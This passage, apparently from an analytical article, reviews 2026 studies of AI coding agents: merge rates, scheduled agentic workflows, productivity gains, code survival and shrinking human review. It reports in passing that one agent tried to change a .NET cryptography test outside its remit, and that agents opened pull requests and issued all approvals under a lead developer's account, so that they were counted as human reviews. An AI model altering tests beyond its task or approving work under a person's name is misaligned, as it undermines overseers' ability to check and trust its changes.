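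The figures can't show that, because people decide how long to continue. A conversation may end after one turn because the developer only asked why a test failed and needs no pull request, or because the first attempt was hopeless. Someone who sends twelve messages probably wanted a code change from the start and saw enough progress to continue. Long conversations also take more of a person's attention. At the one-turn rate, twelve separate requests would produce between two and three merged pull requests, probably for smaller tasks.

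Automations also differ from one-turn conversations. A team can improve an automation's instructions after every bad run, while a developer may type a prompt in a hurry and use it only once. But an automation starts whether or not there is anything to do. A security agent that finds no flaw should not open a pull request, yet the calculation in the table would count that run as a failure. Cursor could help settle the question by publishing merge rates for pull requests opened by automations, for each kind of task.

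Public data also doesn't separate agents that start with a prompt from those that start without one. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the public output of coding agents, found that 64.6% of the pull requests from Cursor's cloud agents merged over eight weeks in the summer. This rate is close to Cursor's own rates, but it covers all cloud agents, however they started.

### Agents that start themselves

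The largest direct record of self-starting agents is *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 25,014 of GitHub's Agentic Workflows from 5,051 repositories, with records of 4.1 million runs. Among the 6,040 workflows with usable logs, 79% had run on a schedule. Some event triggers fire far more often. Only 59 workflows used one particular pull request trigger, but they produced 13% of the logs.

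Run counts can greatly overstate how much work agents do. About two-thirds of the 1.6 million log archives that Khelifi, Li and colleagues downloaded were empty. In an early check of 2,900 empty archives, 2,699 came from runs in which every job was skipped, so an event had started the workflow but no agent had done anything.

Of the archives with content, 31.7% came from failed runs. In one run, a security policy prevented an agent from reading the issue it was supposed to sort. In another, an agent had just found a new test failure in Microsoft's .NET when the AI provider rejected its login. Better judgment by the agent would not have prevented either failure. A run that GitHub marks as successful may still have produced a useless report, and the dataset does not measure usefulness.

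In January 2026, GitHub reported that people had merged 57 of 59 pull requests from an agent that updates its documentation every day, and all 10 from an agent that maintains a glossary. The rates were lower for work that a person started. People merged 514 of 761 pull requests from an agent that runs only when a developer types a command. Another agent's reports on how the project uses outside libraries led to 74 pull requests, of which people merged 58. In GitHub's example, an employee first had to ask for the report to be turned into tasks. The rates probably differ because documentation is easier to get right. GitHub's staff also built these agents for their own project, so they may have been unusually willing to merge the results.

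Data on older bots also suggest that the task and the setup matter more than who starts the work. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) examined 35,411 pull requests at nf-core, a community that maintains software for analyzing scientific data. People had 97% of their pull requests merged, compared with 72% for Dependabot and 98% for Renovate, two bots that update libraries.

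Automations also need upkeep, which merge rates don't measure. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) studied 1,248 instruction files with a median length of about 557 words. Among files with at least 120 days of activity, 78% were still receiving updates in the fourth month. Some of this work is useful. For example, .NET maintainers corrected the instructions after an agent tried to change a cryptography test that it should have left to specialists. But a fair estimate of the time automations save would subtract the time spent on upkeep.

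### Twice the pull requests at one company

The strongest company study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that developers prompt. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, with no limit on spending.

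Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. They found a gain of about 1.5 times at April 2026 levels of use. The true effect on the company could be anywhere between the two figures, because better models and AI reviewers may have helped everyone at once. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the gain remains uncertain.

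The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Output rose 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones it rose 12%, which is too small to distinguish from chance, so a team with an old codebase has little reason to expect its output to double.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. Reversals per developer did rise, though more slowly than pull requests, so the company had more faulty changes to undo. Counting reversals also misses faults that someone repairs with a new change, as it does in Vercel's count of unreviewed merges. When He and colleagues looked for such repairs, they found no increase after AI-written changes, but they could match them only by author, repository and date.

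The reversal rate stayed flat while review changed. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The study can't separate the effects of these changes. The reversal rate may have stayed flat because the AI reviewers were effective, because the skipped human reviews would have caught little, or because some faults have not yet been found.

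### From code to releases

A merged pull request is still several steps away from software that someone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's records of Copilot use. They compared the change in output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

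| Output | Level after adopting autocomplete and both kinds of agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 for commits is the 180% increase that people often quote from this study. Autocomplete accounts for 40 percentage points of the increase, developer-supervised agents for 100, and autonomous agents for 40. The autonomous agents were those from Copilot and Codex, and people gave them their tasks. Demirer and colleagues excluded Cursor's cloud agents because they made up too little of the public activity.

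Their explanation is that each stage needs both the previous stage's output and human effort, and that extra code can't easily replace the effort. They express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that more code is worthless without more effort, while a value above one would mean that code could largely make up for missing effort. At 0.25, with effort unchanged, even unlimited code could multiply the next stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ is the percentage by which that output rises when the amount of code grows by 1%. If θ is 0.5, the limit is 1.26, a gain of 26%.

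If this is right, it supports Cursor's reason for building Automations, at least those that reduce reviewers' work. But the study didn't test tools that take over review or release.

Demirer and colleagues could calculate the release figure only for the small minority of developers who had published releases shortly before adopting AI. The figure also counts only packaged versions on GitHub, so a company like the online shop, which puts new code straight onto its servers, might show no releases. The study averages percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain, and one who goes from 100 to 110 counts as a 10% gain.

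Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### What happens after the merge

Merge rates and later repairs are the usual ways to judge individual agents, and both can mislead. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) analyzed 11,048 closed pull requests by agents, including 717 inspected by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejected ones showed a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Of those merged, 15.4% had needed feedback or direct changes from a reviewer.

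*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reversed Codex's changes about half as often as human-written ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Cursor's rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate for human-written changes. These results and the company study make it unlikely that agent-written code leads to widespread reversals, at least among changes that people chose to merge.

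Studies disagree about how long agents' code lasts before someone changes it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analyzed 854,139 lines in 88 ways to find out why. In 15 of 22 analyses comparing Devin with people across repositories, developers changed Devin's code sooner. But these analyses treated every line as independent, although a single commit often changes many lines in the same repository. After Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference. Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. That may reflect good quality, but code also lasts when nobody uses it or developers are afraid to change it.

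### Who started the work and who reviewed it

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) classifies at least 96% of pull requests from Cursor, Devin and Copilot as "agent-initiated", meaning that the agent made the first commit. A person may well have asked for that work, so the figure doesn't show how often agents start without a prompt. Most of the study's 29,585 pull requests date from mid-2025, before Cursor had Automations. People performed nearly all of the merges.

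How often a person reviews such changes depends on the project. Amplifying found human reviews on 77.8% of the merged pull requests it sampled from Cursor's agents in company-owned or better-known repositories, but on only 35.8% across all repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 224 organizations that work on AI and found that about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI received a human review, compared with less than 30% of those from people who run fleets of agents. These people may resemble heavy users of automations. However, agents explain only part of the gap, because only about half of these people's pull requests received a review in early 2024, before such agents existed.

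Even these rates may be too high, because GitHub records which account acted, not whether a person or an agent was using it. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined 786 merged pull requests at a financial technology startup. The lead developer's account opened 428 of them with no sign of AI. Transcripts of agent sessions were available for 342 of these, and in 330 of those cases an agent had issued the command that opened the pull request. Agents also submitted all 86 approvals from that account in the period checked. A study that relied on account names would have counted those approvals as human reviews.

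The same problem affects comparisons between agents and people. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that undisclosed agent pull requests outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1, so a sample of supposedly human work may contain a lot of agent-written code. To learn whether its automations help, a team should therefore record what started each pull request and whether a person read it, then follow the change until customers use it.
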